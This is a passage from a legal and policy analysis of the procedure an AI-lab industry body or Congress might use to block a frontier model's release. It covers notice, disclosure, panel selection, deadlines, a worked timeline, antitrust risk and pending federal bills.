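The body could give the fifth lab a summary that leaves out the test questions and answers. It might say that the model gave useful help with 14 of 20 steps in making a toxin, when the limit was 10. The lab would know what it had to disprove, but it could not find mistakes that don't show in the summary, such as graders counting facts from a school textbook as dangerous help or testing an early version without its safeguards.

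In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* (2012), the Ninth Circuit reviewed the Treasury's decision to freeze an Oregon charity's assets partly on the basis of classified evidence. The court held that the Treasury should have tried to reduce the unfairness, for example by providing an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the material. The charity gained little from winning this point, because the judges thought neither step would have changed the result.

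The body can also show the full evidence to the lab's outside lawyers, who promise not to disclose it to their client. American courts often do this in trade secret disputes. In *Brown Bag Software v. Symantec* (1992), the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that barred a software company's in-house lawyer from seeing a rival's secrets directly but let an independent consultant examine them. The lawyer advised his employer on matters where he could hardly avoid using the secrets.

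Eldridge faced a milder version of the same restriction. He could not read the medical reports in his own file, but any representative he chose could, even a friend. Powell called the restriction "curious" but not significant. The restriction would matter more to a lab, because lawyers who have never trained a model may not notice that the testers set it up incorrectly, and they could not ask the lab's engineers.

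British judges have set a minimum for what clients must be told when their lawyers see evidence that they cannot. In a 2009 case about suspected terrorists, *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF*, the House of Lords held that the suspects must know enough about the allegations to give their lawyers useful instructions, even if the government kept its sources secret. The same minimum would be sensible for a blocked lab. Its lawyers could then ask the engineers about the test in general terms without revealing the test questions.

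An independent technical expert, approved by both sides and bound to secrecy, would be more useful than a lawyer alone. The expert could read the full report, repeat part of the test and tell the panel whether the result was sound. But the lab would have to trust someone who knew its model less well than its own staff did. The lab could also reasonably object if the expert had recently worked for one of the other four labs.

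A closed hearing harms the accused lab the least, because its own people can stay in the room. The lab mainly loses the chance to put public pressure on the body. Outsiders also cannot judge whether the panel was fair, though the body could help them by publishing a short decision without the dangerous details. The majority in *Silver* suggested closing hearings to protect informants.

Whether the body should name a whistleblower depends on what the person's evidence is meant to prove. If an employee reports that the model can write working malware, the body can test the model and rely on the result, so the lab has little need to know who spoke. But if the employee says that managers deleted a bad test result, the panel may have to decide whom to believe. The Supreme Court accepted written evidence in Eldridge's case partly because medical reports seldom raise that question. If the panel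 will not name the employee, it should look for records that support the accusation rather than rely on the accusation alone.

The body must also keep the fifth lab's commercial secrets from its rivals, because any hearing brings antitrust risk. Companies planning a merger often give sensitive data only to a "clean team" of outsiders or staff who do not work on pricing or products. A body of labs could likewise let only the panel, the evaluators and outside lawyers see the full file. The four labs' executives would then know too little about the model to cast an informed vote, which is another reason to leave the decision to the panel.

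## What procedure would a peer veto over an AI release need?

The four labs that voted to block the fifth lab's model made three mistakes. They judged a competitor, would not name the test the model had failed, and decided before the fifth lab could reply. The procedure below avoids these mistakes and still produces a ruling in under two weeks. It is new, but it borrows from the rules for stock exchanges, hospitals and sports bodies. No body of AI labs has adopted it, no court has ruled on it, and all its deadlines and voting rules are proposals.

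The procedure for a peer veto must specify the main things Anthropic listed for a pause. In an essay on AI systems that build their own successors, the company wrote that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). For a peer veto, a failed test triggers the stop, an independent panel adjudicates, and the stop ends on a fixed date unless the industry body proves its case again.

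### The twelve parts

In the table, "required" means that a lab denied that part of the procedure would probably win a claim for fair procedure or due process, if a court first decided that the body owed the lab such a process. "Prudent" means that leaving the part out would give the lab useful evidence. "Optional" means that the part makes little legal difference but may help the body work better. Antitrust law requires none of the twelve parts, and including them would not make a stop lawful if it is illegal per se.

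| Part | Proposed rule | Claim it answers | Authority | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release criteria | Numerical limits, published 30 days before they apply, that bind all five labs | Antitrust, fair procedure | *Blalock*, *Deesen*, *Pinsker* (1974) | Prudent |
| Who may object | Any member, the outside evaluator or the body's staff, in a signed statement with a test result attached | Antitrust | *Hydrolevel* | Prudent |
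| Notice | States the rule, test, score, limit, proposed stop and deadline for a reply | Fair procedure, due process | *Pinsker* (1974), *Ralls* | Required |
| Disclosure | The lab sees all the evidence except test questions and other labs' secrets; a neutral expert sees everything | Fair procedure, due process | *Boermeester*, *Ralls* | Required; the expert is prudent |
| Panel | Three people with no financial tie to any lab | Fair procedure, due process, antitrust | *Gibson*, *Blalock*, California cases | Required |
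| Burden and standard of proof | The staff must show that the model more likely than not exceeds the limit | Fair procedure, due process | *Barchi*, FINRA's temporary orders | Prudent |
| Voting rule | Two votes out of three | Breach of the body's rules | The rules themselves | Optional |
| Written reasons | One page for an interim block, a full decision after the hearing | Fair procedure, antitrust | Securities Exchange Act, *Northwest* | Prudent |
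| Remedy | The narrowest measure that brings the model under the limit | Antitrust | *American Express*, *Alston* | Prudent |
| Expiry date | Ten days for an interim block, 21 days after a ruling | Due process, antitrust | *Barchi*, *Mallen* | Required if due process applies, otherwise prudent |
| Outside appeal | An arbitrator from outside the industry decides within a week | Fair procedure, due process | *Alpine*, Securities Exchange Act | Optional for a private pact; if Congress empowers the body, it needs agency review |
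| Public record | A short decision, published within three days | Antitrust | *Silver* | Optional |

The release criteria matter most, because they determine how hard the panel's job is. If the rules ban models that pose "unacceptable risk", three people have about a week to decide how much danger society should accept. If the rules instead allow a model to give useful help with at most 10 of the 20 steps in making a certain toxin, the panel only has to decide whether the evaluator ran the test properly and counted correctly. Anyone who disagrees with the limit can object while the labs are drafting it.

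The federal government has not published criteria of its own. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the Trump administration's review of new models as a de facto licensing system. In October, the administration had still not published the framework behind the review, and it was unclear which models the framework covered.

Numerical limits can miss a new model that is dangerous in a way nobody thought to measure. The rules could let the panel block such a model once, for ten days, provided that the body immediately sends the evidence to the government. Without this power, the body could not block the release at all. The power is vague enough to invite comparison with the golfers who suspended Jane Blalock, but the short limit makes that comparison less damaging.

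Rivals may object under these rules, because they may be the first to notice a problem. But they must sign the objection, which the boiler-device maker's executives avoided doing in *Hydrolevel*, and attach a result from an outside evaluator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, so evaluators may soon be in place. However, the September accord asks auditors only to check a company's own controls, so the labs would also have to pay for the release tests.

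The staff form a panel by drawing five names at random from a standing list. Three of the five must have trained or tested large models. The restrained lab strikes one name and the staff strike another, which leaves three panelists, at least one of whom has that experience.

No authority specifies how many panelists must agree, but the choice affects how often the panel is wrong. Suppose each of three panelists has a 10 percent chance of misjudging a case, and their mistakes are independent. If two votes are enough to block, the panel blocks 2.8 percent of safe models and clears 2.8 percent of dangerous ones. If all three votes are needed, it blocks only 0.1 percent of safe models but clears 27.1 percent of dangerous ones. Real panelists read the same report and will often make the same mistake, so the 2.8 and 0.1 percent rates would be higher in practice. Still, requiring unanimity protects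 the lab by exposing everyone else to a much greater risk that the panel clears a dangerous model.

The staff carry the burden of proof because they want the stop and have the test results. In *Gunter Harz*, a court accepted the opposite arrangement, in which racket makers had to pay for tests and prove their case. But a lab cannot easily prove that a model is safe in general, and four rivals could exploit a rule requiring such proof. For an interim block on an online service, the staff must show that they will probably win and that serious harm is likely before the full ruling. If the lab is about to publish the weights, the staff need only show reasonable grounds.

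A written procedure also creates a risk for the body, because each part becomes a promise to its members. If the lab has until noon on Saturday to reply and the panel rules that morning, the lab has a simple contract claim, even in a state with no doctrine of fair procedure. The body should therefore promise only deadlines it can meet. The blocked lab should be able to ask for more time if it accepts a longer block.

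### One case, day by day

On Thursday, day 1, an outside evaluator tells the fifth lab and the body's staff that the lab's new model gave useful help with 14 of the 20 steps. The lab plans to launch the model as an online service on Monday. A rival signs an objection by noon. By 6 p.m., the staff have sent the lab a notice stating the test, the score, the limit, the rule and the stop they want, and have drawn five names for the panel.

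The notice starts a standstill that lasts until midnight on Sunday. The lab may not launch early, and no member may cut off its computing power. This does not harm the lab, because it was not going to launch before Monday. On Friday, each side strikes a name.

The lab sends its first written reply by noon on Saturday, day 3, saying that the graders counted facts from school textbooks as dangerous help. On Sunday, the panel holds a two-hour closed hearing by video. The objecting rival answers questions and then leaves. Two of the three panelists vote for an interim block, because the score is well over the limit and a recipe leaked on the first day can't be recalled. They send the lab a page of reasons that night. The block runs for ten days, from Monday, day 5, to the end of day 14.

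During the first week of the block, a neutral expert repeats the test with full access to the questions. The expert finds that two of the 14 steps really were textbook facts, which lowers the score to 12. The lab's full reply, due on Friday, day 9, proposes a filter on the relevant chemistry and biology questions. The expert tests the filtered model over the weekend, and it scores 6.

The panel holds a full hearing on Monday, day 12. The next day it rules that the unfiltered model exceeds the limit but that the filter solves the problem. The lab launches the filtered version that afternoon, eight days late. The unfiltered version stays blocked for another 21 days, from day 14 to day 34. The body publishes a two-page decision on day 16, without the test questions. The lab also has until day 16 to appeal to the arbitrator, who would have to decide by day 23.

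To renew the block, the staff must apply by day 27 with a fresh test of the latest version. By then the lab has retrained the model, which scores 9 without the filter. The staff do not apply, and the block lapses. If the model had still scored 12, the panel could have renewed the block until day 55, but only if the staff proved their case again.

The timetable's riskiest feature is that the interim block lapses on day 14 even if the panel has not ruled. A dangerous model could then go on sale because a panelist was ill. The body can reduce that risk by naming substitutes in advance, and the rules could allow a short extension when the lab causes the delay. Keeping the block in place until the panel rules would remove the risk, but it would also let the body keep a model off the market by delaying the ruling.

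### Can the procedure keep up with releases?

A procedure designed for doctors would be too slow for a lab whose competitor released four models in seven weeks. The 1986 health-care law's standard timetable gives a doctor at least 60 days before the hearing. If a lab used all of that time while its model stayed blocked, the competitor could release four or five models before the hearing began. If the lab asked for a hearing on the first day, it would still wait 30 days, and the competitor could release about two models in that time.

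Long notice is useful to doctors because most of them keep treating patients while they prepare, but a lab already under a block loses money in that time. Suppose its model would earn $200 million over a three-month lead, or about $2.2 million a day. The eight-day delay in the worked case would cost about $18 million. Four weeks, roughly what FINRA's rules allow for a temporary order, would cost about $62 million if the launch had to wait. A 60-day wait would cost about $133 million, two-thirds of the lead's value.

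Courts sometimes move fairly quickly too. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its formal letter on 4 March, and a district court had granted the company a preliminary injunction by 1 April (Faegre Drinker, 2026). But a judge who acted as fast in the five-lab case would still rule about two weeks after the panel.

The labs could avoid most of the delay by testing earlier. If the evaluator reported 14 days before the planned launch, the panel would rule a day or two before the launch, and a lab that won would lose no time. But developers often keep changing a model until they release it, so the evaluator would need to run a short check on the final version. Early testing also means that people outside the lab would know the launch date two weeks in advance. Only the evaluator and the body's staff should know it, and the staff should tell the lab's rivals nothing until there is a result to object to.

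Frequent releases would strain the evaluators more than the panel. If each of the five labs released four models every seven weeks, the evaluators would have to test about 150 models a year. If one release in 30 drew an objection, the panel would hear five cases.

### The same case with one fault

Suppose the Thursday notice says only that the model failed a safety test. On Saturday, the lab can say little more than that it disagrees. Nobody points out the textbook facts or suggests the filter, and the panel blocks the whole model. This fault most helps the lab's fair-procedure claim, since the orthodontists' societies lost to Pinsker for much the same reason. The lab can also sue for breach of the rules, which entitled it to the name of the test. In an antitrust case, it can argue that the body kept quiet because its real reason was commercial.

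The government gave a partial example in June 2026, when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic responded by blocking access for all users. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the administration had effectively forced the models offline with no public explanation. Withholding the reasons from the public is less serious than withholding them from the lab, which may still be told in private. But it leaves other developers guessing what would get their own models blocked.

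Suppose the notice is complete, but an executive from one of the four rivals casts the panel's deciding vote on Sunday. If due process applies, this may be the lab's best claim, because the court in *Gibson* disqualified optometrists who had a similar financial interest. If the pact is private, the lab would rely mainly on California's requirement of an unbiased tribunal, and would use the vote as evidence of motive in an antitrust case.

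The body could not defeat a constitutional claim by arguing that the final ruling was unanimous and the executive's vote therefore made no difference. In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the Supreme Court ordered a new decision because a state judge who should have withdrawn had taken part, although his vote had not decided the case. A court reviewing a private body might be more forgiving.

The third fault is the most expensive. The rules let an interim block last "until the panel decides", the expert falls ill, and the ruling comes on day 94. By then the model has been off the market for 90 days and the lab has lost the full $200 million. If the stop broke antitrust law, the judgment would be $600 million, compared with about $53 million for the eight-day delay. A long stop also makes the antitrust claim easier to prove, because its effect on competition is easier to measure.

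The missing expiry date helps the lab with two other claims. Under *Barchi*, a suspension with no prompt hearing violates due process. Under *Potvin*, the lab must show that the body's power can significantly impair an ordinary developer's business, which is much easier after three months than after a week. None of this requires anyone on the body to have behaved badly.

### Weaker designs

The labs could give up some control in return for less legal risk. Felstead compares several versions of a coordinated pause. He sees little antitrust concern when each lab decides for itself under public pressure. He considers a formal pact to pause the riskiest, because a court could treat it as a bare agreement to limit output. Under a middle option, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. He finds this easier to defend than a pact, though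 one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's product.

Felstead also points out that verification, penalties for defection and other features that make a pause work are good evidence of an illegal agreement. The twelve-part procedure has the same problem, because it would produce a signed rulebook, a vote and a published decision, all of which a customer's lawyer could show a jury.

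The panel could issue only an advisory finding. In the worked case, it would announce that the unfiltered model exceeded the limit and recommend the filter, and the lab could ignore it. Its legal position would then resemble that of the American Petroleum Institute, which won a lawsuit over its refusal to grant its monogram to a maker of sucker rods. The labs would have to avoid any understanding about how to act on the finding, because an agreement among cloud companies to drop the model would turn the finding into a boycott.

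An advisory finding works best on a lab that cares what its customers think. It works badly when the people at risk are strangers to the customers, since a customer who wants the unfiltered model may not mind that it can help someone make a toxin.

Another option is a short automatic delay. Every lab would promise to wait seven days after a failed test, and could then release the model despite any objections. The delay would cost the fifth lab about $16 million and give it time to build the filter, while the other labs warned the government. Nobody would vote, so there would be no panel to accuse of bias. But the promise would still be an agreement among competitors about when to sell. The harm to competition would be small, which would help the labs under the rule of reason but not under the per se rule.

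The labs could also refer the matter to a regulator. On day 1, the staff would send the test result to the Commerce Department and ask it to act. This carries the least antitrust risk because it is joint lobbying, provided that the four labs do not also agree to block the model themselves. It works only if the regulator has the power to stop a release and can use it before Monday. The official prerelease review is formally voluntary, though labs may be under pressure to comply, and export controls are a clumsy way to deal with one failed test.

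Without a statute, the labs would probably do best to combine an advisory finding with an immediate referral. The panel, the notice and the reply would still be worth having, because a finding that still stands after the lab has replied is more persuasive to customers and officials. This combination cannot stop a lab determined to launch on Monday. A veto could, but until Congress acts it would expose all five labs to a lawsuit they might well lose.

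### How would Congress block a model?

In June, Felstead called a statute the cleanest solution to the antitrust problem but saw no sign that one was coming. By early December, there were three serious bills. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day later. The third bill is Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act.

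Anthropic had also circulated a draft bill, which leaked in October. It differs from the others in sending the decision to a judge.

| Proposal | Who could stop a release | Basis for a stop | Who would test the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act draft | The Commerce Secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous | Government evaluators inside the company |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator, by withholding approval | No release without approval | Independent verification organizations |
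| Revised FRONTIER Act | The government | The model is dangerous; no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organizations |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, at Commerce's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of very serious harm | Registered evaluators, whom the lab may pay |

Anthropic's draft bill gives a lab the most protection before its model is blocked. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a model could be blocked only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the Commerce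 Department would have to make its own detailed case to a judge, who would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The criticism is fair because, although a judge might consider that harm anyway, the developer's lawyers could argue that a statute listing only the harms of a block rules out considering anything else.

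Timing would be a serious problem in the five-lab case. Evaluators who find an imminent risk have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell Commerce. If they finished at nine on Thursday morning and used all that time, Commerce would hear on Sunday morning and have about a day before the launch to write its case, find a judge and win. A score of 14 out of 20 might not be enough, because it shows that the model can help somebody make a toxin, but not that anyone is about to.

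Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the court's role but accepted that the standard must not be too high for anyone to use the power. He compared the proposal to existing law on urgent dangers at work (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Mowshowitz replied that some mistakes with frontier AI are permanent, so the government should take a model down first and argue afterward. He wanted a formal procedure for this, with a quick challenge in court, and thought the June episode had shown the damage an improvised one can do.

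The law Cimino mentioned is closer to Mowshowitz's position than their argument suggests. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, a judge can order an employer to remove an imminent danger without first notifying the employer, but such an order lasts at most five days. A similar rule for AI would let the government act before Monday but require it to justify the order by the weekend. It would suit the worked case well, because the panel's Sunday hearing and ten-day block follow much the same idea.

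Under the SAFE AI draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect only after 18 months, Hashim and colleagues write. A lab blocked in the meantime might have no federal safety standard to compare its model with. The sponsors promised "strong government oversight and due process" in their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), but it does not list the steps. Because the government would be giving the order, the Constitution would require some form of notice and reply, probably along the lines of the Anthropic and Ralls cases.

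The draft would also let federal officials limit how fast a company's models improve. The twelve-part procedure would not suit such a limit, because it isn't tied to a launch date or a single test result. A company could spend months arguing about how to measure its rate of progress.

Under the MONITOR Act, a model could not go on sale without approval, so the regulator would not need an interim block and delay would hurt only the lab. The equivalent of an expiry date would be a rule that approves the model if the regulator misses a deadline to decide. That would create the same risk as the block that lapses on day 14, so Congress might prefer to let the lab ask a court to order a decision.

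Someone must also be able to carry out a stop ordered after launch. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). If developers had a reliable switch, a regulator or a panel could more often let an online service launch and hold the hearing while the service runs.
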